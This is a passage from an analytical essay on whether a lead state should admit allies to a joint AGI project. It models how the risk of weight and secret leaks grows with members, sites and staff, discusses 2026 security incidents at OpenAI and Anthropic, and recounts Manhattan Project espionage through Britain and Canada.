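Joint building could still reduce the risk of theft if it replaced several separate projects with one. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines this argument for a merger of Western laboratories closely tied to the US government. Each laboratory has its own networks, security staff and models, and a weakness in any of them may be enough for a thief. A merged project would have fewer systems to defend and more money to defend them. It would probably also get the government's best protection, which could be decisive. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a RAND finding that, without government help, it may be impossible to stop a determined state from stealing weights.

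But a merger would also show China which project to target. Forethought expects that a single national project might provoke more serious attacks, and sooner, before its defences were ready. The US government could also protect companies without merging them, by imposing strict standards on several companies or helping each of them meet those standards.

The size of a merged project can also make it harder to secure. Merging reduces the number of security systems, but the number of people and buildings depends on how much work is being done. Suppose three laboratories would otherwise employ 100 people each. If the government merges them and then expands the project to stay ahead of China, the project might employ 1,000 people, all of whom a foreign service could try to recruit, instead of 300.

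Putting the same 300 people in one organisation would probably shrink the attack surface, because the security staff would have one set of software to check instead of three. But governments are unlikely to go to the trouble of a merger and then keep the effort the same size. Forethought's plan for an international project calls for much larger training runs, which would certainly need more chips and buildings, though perhaps not many more researchers.

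Forethought concludes that the weights of a single project would be harder to steal but a more tempting target, and does not claim to know which effect is larger. It is somewhat more confident that a merger would stop weaker thieves than that it would stop China, which has both the skill and the strongest motive. Its best guess in 2024 was that merging would do more harm than good, mainly by concentrating power. The 2026 plan is meant to address that concern by having governments restrain each other, but this brings back the security risk of involving more governments.

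The security argument for a single project is a weaker reason for a lead state to admit a new member than it appears. Most of the security gain comes from merging companies, and most of those companies are American, so the United States could get that gain without admitting anyone. Britain is a partial exception because Google DeepMind is based there. Admitting New Zealand would add people and offices to defend without removing any, because it has no frontier laboratory to close.

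### Whether membership removes the motive to steal or compete

There is also a more general argument that admitting a state can reduce leaks even if it has no laboratory to merge. A state left outside has reason to steal the model or build its own. Thieves could then target that second model too, or its makers might release the weights for anyone to download. An open release is intentional, so it isn't a leak, but it can give the same people access to a powerful model. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* adds that excluded states might demand the weights by threatening war or withholding parts needed to make chips. A consortium that included the whole chip supply chain would face fewer adversaries able to make such threats.

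The argument depends heavily on the country. China has the most to gain from stealing, so removing its motive would help the most, but it is hard to imagine terms that would satisfy both Beijing and Washington. At the other extreme, New Zealand has little prospect of building a frontier model and no obvious reason to steal an ally's. France fits the argument best. The French company Mistral has come fairly close to the frontier at a lower cost, as Abecassis and colleagues point out, and has published model weights. Yet Forethought's list of nine founding countries includes New Zealand and not France. The list favours countries that already share intelligence or control part of the chip supply, and it would look different if it were meant to prevent competing projects.

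Admitting a state to the project may also change that state's behaviour, but it doesn't deter theft by states outside the coalition. A French government with a stake in the project might stop funding a rival and tell its spies to leave the project alone. A Chinese intelligence service would still have as much reason to recruit a French engineer, who would have more secrets to sell once France had joined.

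Membership may not satisfy a state unless the lead state gives up some control. Wan and colleagues argue for a multinational project partly because the American export controls of June 2026 cut European organisations off from one of Anthropic's models only ten days after they got access. The United States restored access on 1 July, but by August Wan and colleagues were citing the episode as a reason for Europe to have its own models. They also want a say in how developers train and test models, which hosted access would not provide. If their view is typical, access that the lead state can withdraw will not stop allies from wanting to build their own models. Keeping a copy of the weights in the ally's territory might, but it would expose far more than hosted access does.

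Intelsat gives the argument some support. European governments considered threatening to set up a rival satellite system, realised that they lacked the technology and joined instead. Forethought reports that Intelsat then kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for more than a decade. But Canada launched a domestic satellite in 1972, France and Germany launched a regional one in 1974, and the European organisation Eutelsat had a regional system operating by 1982. The countries were still Intelsat members throughout. They seem to have started competing once they were able to, so it is hard to say how much of the delay was due to membership. Still, if AGI is only a few years away, a ten-year delay would work as well as a permanent one.

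Canada is a more recent case. It has belonged to the Five Eyes for decades, and at Évian its prime minister reportedly accepted the idea of an American-led AI coalition. Yet *Canada's AI Playbook*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in November 2026, describes Canada as building sovereign AI capacity to rely less on American technology companies. Sharing intelligence has evidently not removed Canada's wish for its own AI. But Canada has never been offered a vote or a share in a joint frontier model, so we cannot infer from this what it would do as a founder of Forethought's project.

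Better evidence would come from a state that had a serious project to give up. If it joined and then closed or shrank that project while similar states outside kept going, membership would be a likely cause. A change in its companies' habits, such as an end to open releases, would also suggest that membership had an effect. Inspections would make the evidence harder to interpret, because a member that stopped training large models might have lost the opportunity rather than the desire. Theft is harder to study because the most successful thefts may never be discovered, but counterintelligence services could compare how often they caught a state's agents before and after it joined. The lead state would then have to weigh any improvement against leaks through the new member's staff and sites.

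## How the chance of a leak grows with members, sites and people

To decide whether a candidate is worth admitting, the lead state needs a rough estimate of how much one more member raises the chance of a leak. Nobody has measured this for any ally, but a simple formula shows how members' risks combine and which facts about a candidate matter most.

### When every member is a separate risk

Suppose that all the members of a coalition hold the same secret, such as the weights of one model, and that a single leak is enough to lose it. Each member *i* has some probability pᵢ of leaking the secret over the next five years. Suppose also that the risks are independent, so that a leak from one member would say nothing about the chance of a leak from another. The secret then survives only if every member keeps it. The chance of that is the product of each member's chance of keeping it, so the probability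 P of at least one leak is:

P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ), or P = 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ)

In an example with invented numbers, the lead state has a 0.20 chance of leaking the secret, and each of ten ordinary allies has a 0.03 chance. The probability that all eleven keep it is 0.80 × 0.97¹⁰, or about 0.59, so P is about 0.41. The ten allies roughly double the risk, even though each is much less likely to leak than the lead state.

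Now suppose the lead state admits only one ally, a weak one with a 0.25 chance of leaking. P rises from 0.20 to 0.40. Admitting nine ordinary allies instead would raise it slightly less, to 0.39. The number of members is therefore a poor guide to the danger unless the members are about equally careful.

A new member *j* adds (1 − P)·pⱼ to the risk, because its leak matters only if the secret would otherwise have survived, which has probability 1 − P. If a leak would do damage D, admitting the member is worthwhile when the benefit exceeds (1 − P)·pⱼ·D. With D set at 100 points, the first ordinary ally would have to bring benefits of more than 2.4 points, and the weak ally more than 20.

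Both pⱼ and D depend on what the ally receives. Suppose misuse of hosted access would do only 5 points of damage. The expected damage from giving the weak ally hosted access would then be at most 0.25 × 5 = 1.25 points, about half that from giving the weights to an ordinary ally.

The same formula works for sites within a country. An ordinary ally's 0.03 might come from three data centres that each have a 1% chance of losing the weights. If a coalition trained one model across five data centres, one in each of five countries, and each had a 2% chance of losing its copy, the sites alone would create a nearly 10% risk of a leak.

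### When a thief attacks only the weakest member

A thief may not try every member. If all of them hold the same weights, one successful theft is enough, so a thief with the resources for a single operation would choose the member most likely to fail. The coalition's risk is then equal to the risk of its weakest member:

P = max pᵢ

In the example, the ten ordinary allies now add no risk, because the lead state is still the easiest target. The weak ally raises the risk only from 0.20 to 0.25.

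| Members holding the secret | Independent risks | Weakest member only |
|---|---|---|
| Lead state alone | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Lead state and ten ordinary allies | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| Lead state and one weak ally | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Lead state, ten ordinary allies and the weak ally | 0.56 | 0.25 |

The two models support different policies. If risks are independent, the lead state should keep the coalition small, because even a careful ally adds to the chance of a leak. If thieves attack only the weakest member, the coalition can grow to any size, provided each new member is at least as secure as the least secure existing one.

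The truth probably lies between the two, usually nearer to independence. Unlike a thief with one shot, a major intelligence service can work on several countries at once and try again after a failure. But members also share weaknesses. If five governments use the same software and it has a flaw, all five may be open to attack in the same week, so their risks are not independent. The chance of at least one leak can never be lower than the highest individual member's risk or higher than the sum of all the members' risks. For the lead state and ten ordinary allies, that means between 0.20 and 0.50.

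Neither model accounts for how a new member might change the other members' risks. Connecting an ally's network to everyone else's might give an intruder a way into all of them. But the ally's counterintelligence service might also catch a spy the lead state had missed.

### When secrets can leak more than once

The factor 1 − P in the admission rule means that each new member adds less risk when the coalition is already more likely to leak, because the secret will probably be lost anyway. If P is already 0.90, another ordinary ally raises it by only 0.003.

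Taken literally, the formula could lead to strange advice. Suppose each ordinary ally brings benefits worth 2 points. The lead state should not admit just one, which would cost 2.4 points, or ten, which would cost 21 points and bring 20. But fourteen would cost 27.8 points and bring 28, so under the formula the lead state should admit either no ordinary allies or at least fourteen.

This happens partly because the example gives the fourteenth ally the same value as the first, whereas a coalition probably gains less from each additional member. But the main problem is the assumption that a secret can leak only once. AI companies keep replacing their models, and a thief who stole this year's weights would want next year's too. A spy can also keep stealing for years. John Walker, a US Navy radioman who worked with codes, spied for 20 years before his arrest in 1985.

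If every leak does new damage, the expected number of leaks matters more than the chance of at least one. With at most one leak per member, the expected number is the sum of the members' probabilities, which is 0.50 for the lead state and ten ordinary allies. Each ordinary ally then adds an expected loss of 0.03 × 100, or 3 points, whether it joins first or fourteenth, so none is worth admitting if each brings a benefit of 2 points.

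The discount for a leaky coalition also does not apply when there are several secrets or several thieves. If China already has an American model's weights, it may still lack the training methods, and an ally that learns those methods puts their full value at risk. Russia might have neither the weights nor the methods. A lead state should therefore count the whole of pⱼ·D against a candidate unless it has good reason to think the same thief would get the same secret anyway.

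### Counting people

Individual people, rather than countries as a whole, are responsible for many leaks. If each of *N* people who know a secret has the same small chance *p* of leaking it in a year, and they act independently, the chance of at least one leak over *t* years is 1 − (1 − p)^(N·t).

The best-known estimate of *p* comes from research on conspiracy theories. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, wanted to know how long a large group could hide something like a faked moon landing. He used three secrets that insiders had exposed:

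- the National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme, with up to 30,000 people over six years
- the Tuskegee experiment, in which American health officials left men with syphilis untreated, with up to 6,700 people over 25 years
- flawed forensic science at the FBI, with up to 500 people over six years

For each case, Grimes assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by the time the secret came out, then worked out how likely each person must have been to leak it. PRISM gave the lowest result, 4.09 in a million per person per year, and Tuskegee gave almost the same. The FBI case gave a figure about 60 times higher. Grimes used the lowest figure to be generous to the conspirators. For the same reason, he counted every employee of the National Security Agency as knowing about PRISM, although most probably did not.

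If each person has a 4 in a million chance of leaking a secret each year, 5,000 people would have about a 10% chance of leaking it within five years, and 50,000 people a 63% chance. Grimes's equation gives about 60% for the larger group, because it treats the chance of at least one leak in a year as the average number of leaks. The result depends far more on which case the leak rate comes from than on the equation. With the FBI figure, 5,000 people would have at least a 97% chance of leaking the secret within five years.

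Grimes also calculated how many people could keep a secret with no more than a 5% chance of failure. The limit is about 2,500 people for five years and about 1,260 for ten. He suspects that conspiracies last more because they have few members than because their members are unusually discreet. Only people who know enough to give the secret away count towards the total. A coalition can therefore reduce the risk without dismissing anyone by dividing its work into compartments, so that each person sees only the parts of the secret they need.

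Grimes's estimate fits espionage poorly, however. Whistleblowers exposed the three secrets he studied because they objected to what their institutions were doing and wanted the public to know. A researcher who thinks an AI alliance is a good idea has no such motive, though some researchers may well object to one. Spies also try to hide that anything has leaked, as Klaus Fuchs did for years while passing atomic secrets to the Soviet Union. The date a secret became public is therefore a poor guide to when a foreign government might have obtained it. Grimes also leaves out theft by outsiders, which may be the larger danger for model weights.

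The errors bias the estimates in different directions. A sample of only exposed secrets leaves out those that people kept, so it may make leaks look too common. Grimes accepts this but thinks his generous headcounts more than make up for it. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, a later paper using the same model, describes the process as memoryless, meaning that the chance of a leak next year does not depend on what has happened so far. This describes spying poorly, because someone who has begun to spy is far more likely than a colleague to pass on secrets next year.

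Records of actual spies give a lower figure. Herbig (2017), in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947 – 2015*, studied 209 Americans who committed espionage-related offences, using a database kept by PERSEREC, a research centre of the US Defense Department. Sixty-seven of them began between 1990 and 2015, or about 2.6 a year. A little over four million Americans held security clearances in 2015. Dividing the yearly number of new spies by the number of cleared people gives about 0.6 per million per year, roughly a seventh of Grimes's figure. At that rate, the risk over five years would be about 1.5% for 5,000 people and 14% for 50,000.

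This comparison is rough. The 67 include people who had no clearance, and the authorities caught a quarter of them before they could pass anything on. Correcting for both would lower the rate. But the database cannot include uncaught spies, and many cleared people never see anything a foreign government would pay for. The staff of a frontier AI project would see such things every day, so their rate could be much higher than the average.

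The total also depends on what counts as spying. The Cato Institute (2021) identified 1,485 people who spied on American soil between 1990 and 2019, or about 50 a year. Its count includes foreigners as well as Americans, and people who stole from companies as well as from the government. That wider definition suits AI laboratories better, since they are companies with many foreign employees. But the count cannot be converted into a rate per person, because nobody knows how many people in American companies had access to secrets worth stealing.

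Herbig's data also help show when counting people makes sense. Among the 67 recent offenders, 60% volunteered, a foreign intelligence service recruited about a quarter, and family or friends drew in the rest. The number of volunteers should rise roughly in proportion to the number of people who know a secret, as the formula assumes. Recruits are different because a foreign service chooses whom to approach. It would look for the ministry or laboratory with the weakest vetting, so recruitment is closer to the model in which thieves attack only the weakest member.

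### The lead state's own risk

Two events in October 2026 suggest that a secret isn't necessarily safe just because it stays in the United States, which debates about admitting allies can obscure. Neither event is known to have exposed any model weights.

On 9 October, the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi citizen, whom prosecutors accuse of hiding a recording device in a conference room. OpenAI found the device on 30 September, plugged into the back of a television, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). Security footage showed the engineer near the room about half a dozen times that month, though he wasn't authorized to use the room. The company then installed a camera, which allegedly recorded him checking behind the television. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights,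 source code or customer data.

The engineer pleaded not guilty in November to the only charge against him, intercepting oral communications, according to the Chinese news site Ifeng's (凤凰网) *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026). He has not been charged with spying for a government. The judge who ordered his release on bail said, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). His lawyer argued that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he stole trade secrets or worked as a Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that the defence was wrong to assume their investigation had ended, Ifeng reported.

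Even if a court acquits him, the device was real, and it shows that a laboratory can be attacked through its meeting rooms. A microphone cannot copy a model's weights, but it can pick up researchers explaining which training methods worked, and protecting the computers that hold the weights does not prevent that.

In the other event, Cathedral, a start-up founded by former members of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency, used AI agents to break into Anthropic's business systems to prove it could be done. Yildirim (2026), in *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic*, reports that the agents found a way in within 12 hours, through flaws in other companies' business software, and reached meeting transcripts, salary details and internal messages. Anthropic said that Cathedral's researchers had earlier spent several days attacking Anthropic's own software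 without success.

Anthropic confirmed the researchers had entered a limited part of its sales, personnel and IT systems, but said they had not reached the weights or code of its AI systems. Its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day, according to Ifeng. Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the importance of its findings and breaking the rules of its bug bounty programme, under which outsiders may test its security. Cathedral sells AI security tools, so it has an interest in making the danger look serious. But Alex Stamos, head of security at the AI company Cognition, reviewed the findings for the *Washington Post* and thought the researchers had found a significant problem.

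Some of the messages discussed advanced AI models. Nobody has reported that they revealed how to train one, but algorithmic secrets are more likely than weights to appear in chat logs and meeting transcripts. Many companies use the same kinds of business software, so a flaw like the ones Cathedral found could expose several laboratories or governments at once.

Two incidents are too few to establish whether the lead state's risk is 0.20 or some other number, but they show why it belongs in the calculation. In the invented example, halving the lead state's risk to 0.10 would lower the risk of the whole eleven-member coalition from 0.41 to 0.34. Excluding four of the ten allies instead would have about the same effect. Excluding all ten would still leave the lead state's own risk of 0.20.

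However, better security at home would make the lead state slightly more cautious about each candidate. If its own risk were 0.10, the first ordinary ally would add 0.027 to the chance of a leak instead of 0.024, because the lead state would be more likely to keep the secret without that ally.

### How long a secret stays worth stealing

A stolen model loses most of its value once anyone can download an equally good one. Abecassis and colleagues estimated that closed models are about three to six months ahead of downloadable ones. If the coalition's models keep that lead, the damage D from losing a set of weights should fall close to zero within about half a year.

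That makes the risk to any one model much smaller than the five-year figures. If the lead state and its ten ordinary allies are equally likely to leak at any time during the five years, their 0.41 chance of a leak over that period becomes about 0.05 over six months. By Grimes's estimate, 5,000 people would have about a 1% chance of leaking a secret in six months, and 50,000 people about a 10% chance.

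But a coalition trying to stay ahead would keep producing new models. If it produced one every six months, it would have ten to protect over five years, one after another. Each would have a 5% chance of leaking while it was still ahead, so the chance of at least one such leak would again be 41%. Replacing models quickly limits how much the coalition loses in a single theft, but it does not make thefts less frequent.

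The damage from a theft also depends on when it happens. A thief who copies the weights on the day training ends gets the full six months, while one who succeeds in the fifth month gets only a few weeks. If a model's value falls steadily, a theft at a random moment does about half the maximum damage. An ally that hosts the training run is therefore more dangerous to the coalition than one that receives the finished weights four months later, even if both protect them equally well. A lead state could limit the damage by giving less secure members only older models, though those members would also gain less from joining.

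The lag is an uncertain measure of how long a secret lasts. It compares publicly available models, so a laboratory that keeps its best model to itself may have a longer lead. The lag also depends partly on leaks, because Chinese developers have used distillation to catch up. If a coalition stopped distillation, downloadable models would probably fall further behind and stolen weights would stay valuable for longer.

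Algorithmic secrets can outlast the model they helped to train. They lose their value when rivals discover the same method or somebody publishes it, which could take weeks or years. An ally that needs the methods to help build models may therefore have to protect them for longer than any single set of weights.

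## The atomic bomb project with Britain and Canada

The Manhattan Project, the American-led programme that built the first atomic bombs, is a rare case in which a lead state admitted allies to its most secret work and later excluded them. Aschenbrenner models his proposed AI alliance on the wartime agreement behind this cooperation. Britain and Canada joined in 1943, Congress ended their access to nuclear secrets in 1946, and the United States resumed sharing with Britain in 1958. Soviet intelligence had spies among both the British and the American staff, so the allies' contributions can be compared with the leaks that came through them.

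### The Quebec Agreement

Roosevelt and Churchill signed the Quebec Agreement on 19 August 1943. In the text reproduced in Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement* (1943), the two governments promised never to use the bomb against each other, and not to use it against anyone else or give third parties any information about the project without each other's consent. The rule on sharing information was stricter than originator control, under which a recipient needs the consent of the state that supplied information to pass it on, because the United States needed British consent to share even its own discoveries.

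A Combined Policy Committee in Washington agreed the programme of work, allocated scarce materials and settled disputes. It had three American members, two British and one Canadian. Canada did not sign the agreement, but Churchill sent its prime minister a copy and told him that Roosevelt had accepted a Canadian member, according to the Churchill Archives Centre (1943).

The agreement had different rules for different kinds of information. Committee members and their immediate technical advisers could exchange everything. Scientists could exchange ideas freely with people working on the same part of the research. The committee had to approve each arrangement for exchanging information about the design and operation of large plants.

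None of these rules covered vetting. In its 1951 report to the US Congress, *Soviet Atomic Espionage*, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy found that the governments had left security clearance methods to the agencies running the project.

### What the allies brought

In 1940, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists at Birmingham University, worked out that a fairly small amount of uranium-235 would make a bomb. A committee of British scientists, code-named MAUD, tested the idea and reported in July 1941 on how to build a bomb. American research was less urgent at the time. Brown recounts in *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation* that Roosevelt's main science advisers first reacted to the report by asking whether the work should continue. After an American review committee read the MAUD reports and reached similar conclusions, Roosevelt ordered an all-out programme.

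Roosevelt proposed a joint project, but the British thought they were ahead and showed little interest. Within a year, they had fallen far behind. The US Army took over the American programme and restricted the exchange of information, and the British minister in charge warned Churchill that Britain's early research was "a dwindling asset". By late 1943, the Americans expected to spend more than a billion dollars in total, while Britain was spending about half a million pounds a year, according to *The British Mission* (Fakley, 1983).

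The United States already had the MAUD report when it signed the Quebec Agreement, so it gained mostly people by admitting Britain. About 35 British scientists worked on uranium separation at Berkeley, and nineteen members of the British Mission went to Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs. Six of the nineteen headed joint groups. James Tuck suggested using explosive lenses, which shape a blast to squeeze the bomb's core evenly from all sides. This method, called implosion, made the plutonium bomb possible.

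Canada supplied uranium from a mine at Great Bear Lake and refined it at Port Hope, Ontario, though most of the project's ore came from the Belgian Congo. Canada also hosted a laboratory in Montreal, where British, Canadian and European refugee scientists designed reactors that used heavy water. Their work led to the NRX reactor at Chalk River, which the Joint Committee still considered the most advanced in North America in 1951. During the war, the laboratory's staff had access to American secrets but contributed little to the bombs, because NRX did not start running until 1947.

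General Leslie Groves, the American in charge of the Manhattan Project, acknowledged that British scientists had helped substantially but thought the United States could have managed without them. Brown describes him as an Anglophobe. According to the Joint Committee, American scientists on the project almost unanimously disagreed with Groves, believing they could not have built the bomb in the time available without their British and Canadian colleagues. Neither view can be tested, but the American scientists had worked with these colleagues and had no obvious reason to exaggerate their importance.

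### Leaks through Britain and Canada

Klaus Fuchs, a German communist, fled to Britain in 1933 and joined its atomic project in 1941. MI5, the British security service, had doubts about him, but he got his clearance after Peierls vouched for him (Kassimeris and Price, 2023, *'What did you do to them Klaus?'*). The National Archives' *Klaus Fuchs, atom spy* dates his offer to spy for the Soviet Union to 1942, so he was already spying when Britain sent him to the United States at the end of 1943.

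Britain assured the Americans in writing that Fuchs was trustworthy. The Americans did not ask what evidence supported this because, in the Joint Committee's words, "the United Kingdom is a sovereign nation". In New York, Fuchs was one of three British scientists with complete access to Columbia University's work on gaseous diffusion, which became the main American method of enriching uranium. He moved to Los Alamos in August 1944 and worked on the implosion bomb until June 1946. Groves and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, each estimated that Fuchs might have advanced the Soviet bomb by a year. The Joint Committee put the combined effect of Fuchs and three other suspected or proven spies at 18 months or more.

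An American investigation might not have caught Fuchs, because he had spent most of his life in Germany, where nobody could check his past during the war. But the British government had known since 1941 of Gestapo reports that he was a communist, which it could not confirm. If the Americans had asked Britain for his file as well as its assurance, they would have had a reason to keep him away from Los Alamos.

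They might have let him in anyway. According to Kassimeris and Price, Britain cleared a significant number of scientists with communist sympathies because winning the war came first. The US Army was no stricter with David Greenglass, who had joined the Young Communist League at 16 and later spied at Los Alamos. The Soviet Union was also an ally, and American security officers devoted much of their effort to German, Italian and Japanese agents.

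The United States continued to accept British clearances after the war, and Britain accepted American ones. In November 1947, Fuchs returned to Washington for a conference to discuss which atomic secrets the three governments could safely release.

Alan Nunn May, a British physicist and secret communist, joined the Montreal laboratory in January 1943. Britain had vouched for him too. Soviet officers at the embassy in Ottawa knew his politics and his job before they approached him. He gave them small samples of uranium-235 and uranium-233 and a written report on what he knew. Nunn May claimed that most of the report was about to be published, but the Joint Committee did not believe him. He had visited the project's Chicago laboratory three times and understood many of the problems of building the plutonium reactors at Hanford in Washington state. Soviet intelligence could therefore learn about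 American reactors from someone based in Canada.

Bruno Pontecorvo, an Italian-born physicist who also worked in Montreal and visited Chicago, secretly moved to the Soviet Union in 1950. The Joint Committee had no proof that he had spied before he left, but it ranked him second only to Fuchs in importance, on the assumption that he would tell the Soviet government everything he remembered.

Donald Maclean handled atomic energy affairs as a diplomat at the British embassy in Washington from 1944 to 1948, and he defected in 1951. He had no part in designing bombs, but he could learn how much uranium the governments had and what they planned to do with it. An AI coalition with a joint policy committee would have officials with similar knowledge, and limiting access to the laboratories would not stop them from leaking it.

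### Leaks through Americans

Theodore Hall, an American physicist, was 19 when he began spying at Los Alamos. In October 1944, he went to the Communist Party's office in New York looking for a way to contact the Soviet Union. He eventually gave a Soviet contact a report on the laboratory's scientists and the basic science of implosion, according to the Nuclear Museum. He did this before Fuchs had delivered anything from Los Alamos. The US government never charged Hall, and the public did not learn about him until 1995, when the government released Soviet messages that its codebreakers had deciphered.

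Greenglass was an Army machinist who made moulds for the explosive lenses. His sister, Ethel Rosenberg, and her husband, Julius, helped recruit him through his wife. He supplied sketches of the moulds and a diagram of the bomb, but when a Soviet official asked for a formula describing the lenses, he lacked the training to provide it. The Joint Committee thought Fuchs probably supplied it later.

George Koval was born in Iowa, moved to the Soviet Union with his family and returned as an agent of Soviet military intelligence. The US Army drafted him and assigned him to the project's sites at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and Dayton, Ohio. Workers at Dayton made polonium for the device that started the bomb's chain reaction.

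The fourth American, Oscar Seborer, was an Army technician at Los Alamos. Klehr and Haynes identified him from declassified FBI files in *Project SOLO and the Seborers* (2019). In 1955, with an FBI informant in the room, a lawyer who had been Seborer's intermediary with Soviet intelligence wrote on a piece of paper that Seborer had handed over "the formula for the 'A' bomb", then burned the paper. The lawyer may have exaggerated, since Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The fourth atomic spy* (2021) concludes that Seborer knew a lot about the bomb's firing circuit but had only a limited view of the whole project.

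Three of the four known Soviet spies at Los Alamos were American. The British Mission still had the higher rate, with one spy among 19 people, compared with three among several thousand Americans. The British case shows that one member of a small allied team can do great damage if their job gives them access to important secrets, but a single case is not enough to show that British staff were generally more dangerous.

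The project had more spies than the rates used earlier would predict. About 200,000 people took part across the three countries. If each had a 4 in a million chance of leaking per year, as Grimes estimated, there would have been two or three leakers in three years. The lower rate from American espionage records would give fewer than one. The project had at least six spies: Fuchs, Nunn May, Hall, Greenglass, Koval and Seborer.

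One reason is that the American and British spies had the same motive. Nearly all of them sympathised with communism, and Hall later said he had feared an American monopoly on the bomb. The risks from different members were not independent, because a cause that attracted scientists in several countries could produce spies in all of them, and their governments were all more worried about Germany than about the Soviet Union.

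### Compartments and where they failed

Groves divided the project into compartments. Workers could discuss their jobs only with designated supervisors, and nobody could travel between sites without Groves's permission, according to the Nuclear Museum. Many of the 200,000 workers did not know they were working on a bomb. The Joint Committee estimated that only a few hundred people could have given the Soviet Union extensive information of vital importance.

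The policy made research harder. The physicist Edward Condon resigned from Los Alamos in April 1943 because he thought the policy would cut the laboratory off from the rest of the project. *Here's your damned organization chart* quotes his complaint to Oppenheimer that it was like working "with three hands tied behind your back".

Oppenheimer persuaded Groves to relax the rules inside Los Alamos, where scientists met at a weekly colloquium to discuss the laboratory's problems. When Groves objected that they were talking too much about the project as a whole, the two men compromised by admitting scientists but not technicians. OSTI, the US Energy Department's scientific information office, records that Groves still forbade discussion of production schedules and of engineering details at Chicago and Oak Ridge, even though Los Alamos needed this information.

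These rules kept Greenglass and Seborer out of the colloquium. Greenglass still picked up information well beyond his own job, but neither man could give a full account of the bomb. The rules limited Fuchs much less, because his work in theoretical physics required him to understand how the parts fitted together. He had also worked in New York before Los Alamos, so he knew about both uranium enrichment and weapon design.

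British scientists did not work in the groups that prepared plutonium or studied its chemistry and metallurgy, but Oppenheimer later wrote that the British Mission had complete access to all information and reports at Los Alamos, including in areas where its members did no work. An AI coalition could make the same mistake by keeping allied researchers off a sensitive team but storing the team's results on a server they can read.

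Groves's security officers were active but missed the most important leaks. They opened more than 1,500 investigations into unauthorised disclosures, according to FAS's *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (2014). The project's internal history, written in 1944, concluded that they had prevented any substantial loss to espionage, as Aftergood (2014) reports in *"Ingenuity" Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage*. In September 1944, a month after Fuchs arrived at Los Alamos, Roosevelt and Churchill were worried about the Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who wanted international control of atomic weapons. They agreed to make sure he leaked nothing to the Russians, according to Atomic Archive's *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal*.

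### What a purely American project would have lost

Even if the United States had excluded Britain and Canada, Hall would still have told the Soviet Union about implosion, and Greenglass would still have supplied his sketches. Seborer and Koval would have had the same jobs. The basic idea of the plutonium bomb would almost certainly have leaked, along with some details of how to build it.

Without Fuchs, the Soviet Union would have learned much less about how the bomb's parts worked together. He provided measurements and calculations, which were more useful than a machinist's drawings, and he knew more about enriching uranium than any of the known American spies. Los Alamos National Laboratory considers his information almost certainly the most useful that came from the spies there. Keeping Nunn May away from Chicago would also have protected some knowledge of reactors.

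However, excluding Britain would not have stopped Fuchs from spying on the British project. Before the Quebec Agreement, the two countries were still exchanging some information about gaseous diffusion, the subject he was working on. He could still have passed on British research and anything the Americans had already shared. The American project would also have lost Peierls, Frisch and Tuck.

A second leak of the same secret did additional damage. The Joint Committee thought Greenglass was useful to the Soviet Union partly because he confirmed what Fuchs reported. A government that steals a design has to worry that it is wrong or planted, and a second source reduces that worry. This is another reason for a lead state not to discount the risk from a new ally because its own secrets may leak anyway.

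Some American politicians wanted to exclude foreign scientists altogether. After Fuchs's arrest in 1950, Senator John Bricker said the case made him even more certain that they did not belong on atomic projects. But Frisch and Peierls were also foreigners, and four of the six British Mission members who headed groups at Los Alamos were foreign-born. Excluding people born abroad would have kept out Fuchs, but also some of the project's best physicists.

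### How the United States cut Britain off

At Hyde Park in September 1944, Roosevelt promised Churchill that full collaboration would continue after the war. According to Brown, Roosevelt never told anyone in his government about the promise, and it had no effect after his death. In November 1945, President Truman signed a new memorandum with the British and Canadian prime ministers calling for "full and effective cooperation". The governments soon disagreed about what this meant. According to *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, by the State Department adviser Arneson, Prime Minister Clement Attlee wanted help with Britain's plutonium reactors, but Truman said he had agreed only to share basic science.

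Meanwhile, Congress was debating a bill by Senator Brien McMahon to put atomic energy under civilian control. The original version allowed some international exchange of scientific information. In February 1946, the public learned of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, which a clerk at the Soviet embassy had exposed by defecting with documents, and Nunn May's arrest followed. Congress changed the title of one section from "Dissemination of Information" to "Control of Information", and Truman signed the McMahon Act in August. The law restricted civilian as well as military information, and people who communicated it illegally could face the death penalty.

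The spy scandal strengthened the case for secrecy, but the United States had other reasons to stop sharing. Officials worried that an enemy could easily attack plutonium reactors in Britain, and that a new secret agreement would undermine talks at the United Nations on international control. Many Americans also wanted to keep their monopoly. Fuchs's spying played no part in the decision, because nobody identified him as a spy until three years later.

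Britain still had some leverage because it received half of the newly available uranium. Its stocks grew while the American programme ran short, so the United States reopened negotiations in 1947. In January 1948, the two countries and Canada replaced the Quebec Agreement with a looser arrangement. The United States got most of the uranium and no longer needed British consent to use the bomb. In return, Britain got exchanges in nine technical areas, though the McMahon Act kept these narrower than it wanted. Britain's control of uranium gave it more bargaining power than its past scientific help had.

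After the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, Britain pressed the United States for complete collaboration. Fuchs's exposure in February 1950 ended any chance of that, and the defections of Pontecorvo and Maclean increased American distrust. Attlee's government introduced more intrusive vetting for atomic workers, partly to reassure Washington. Some British scientists lost access to classified work as a result, and MI5 kept Fuchs's closest colleagues under surveillance for years.

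### What exclusion cost and what it protected

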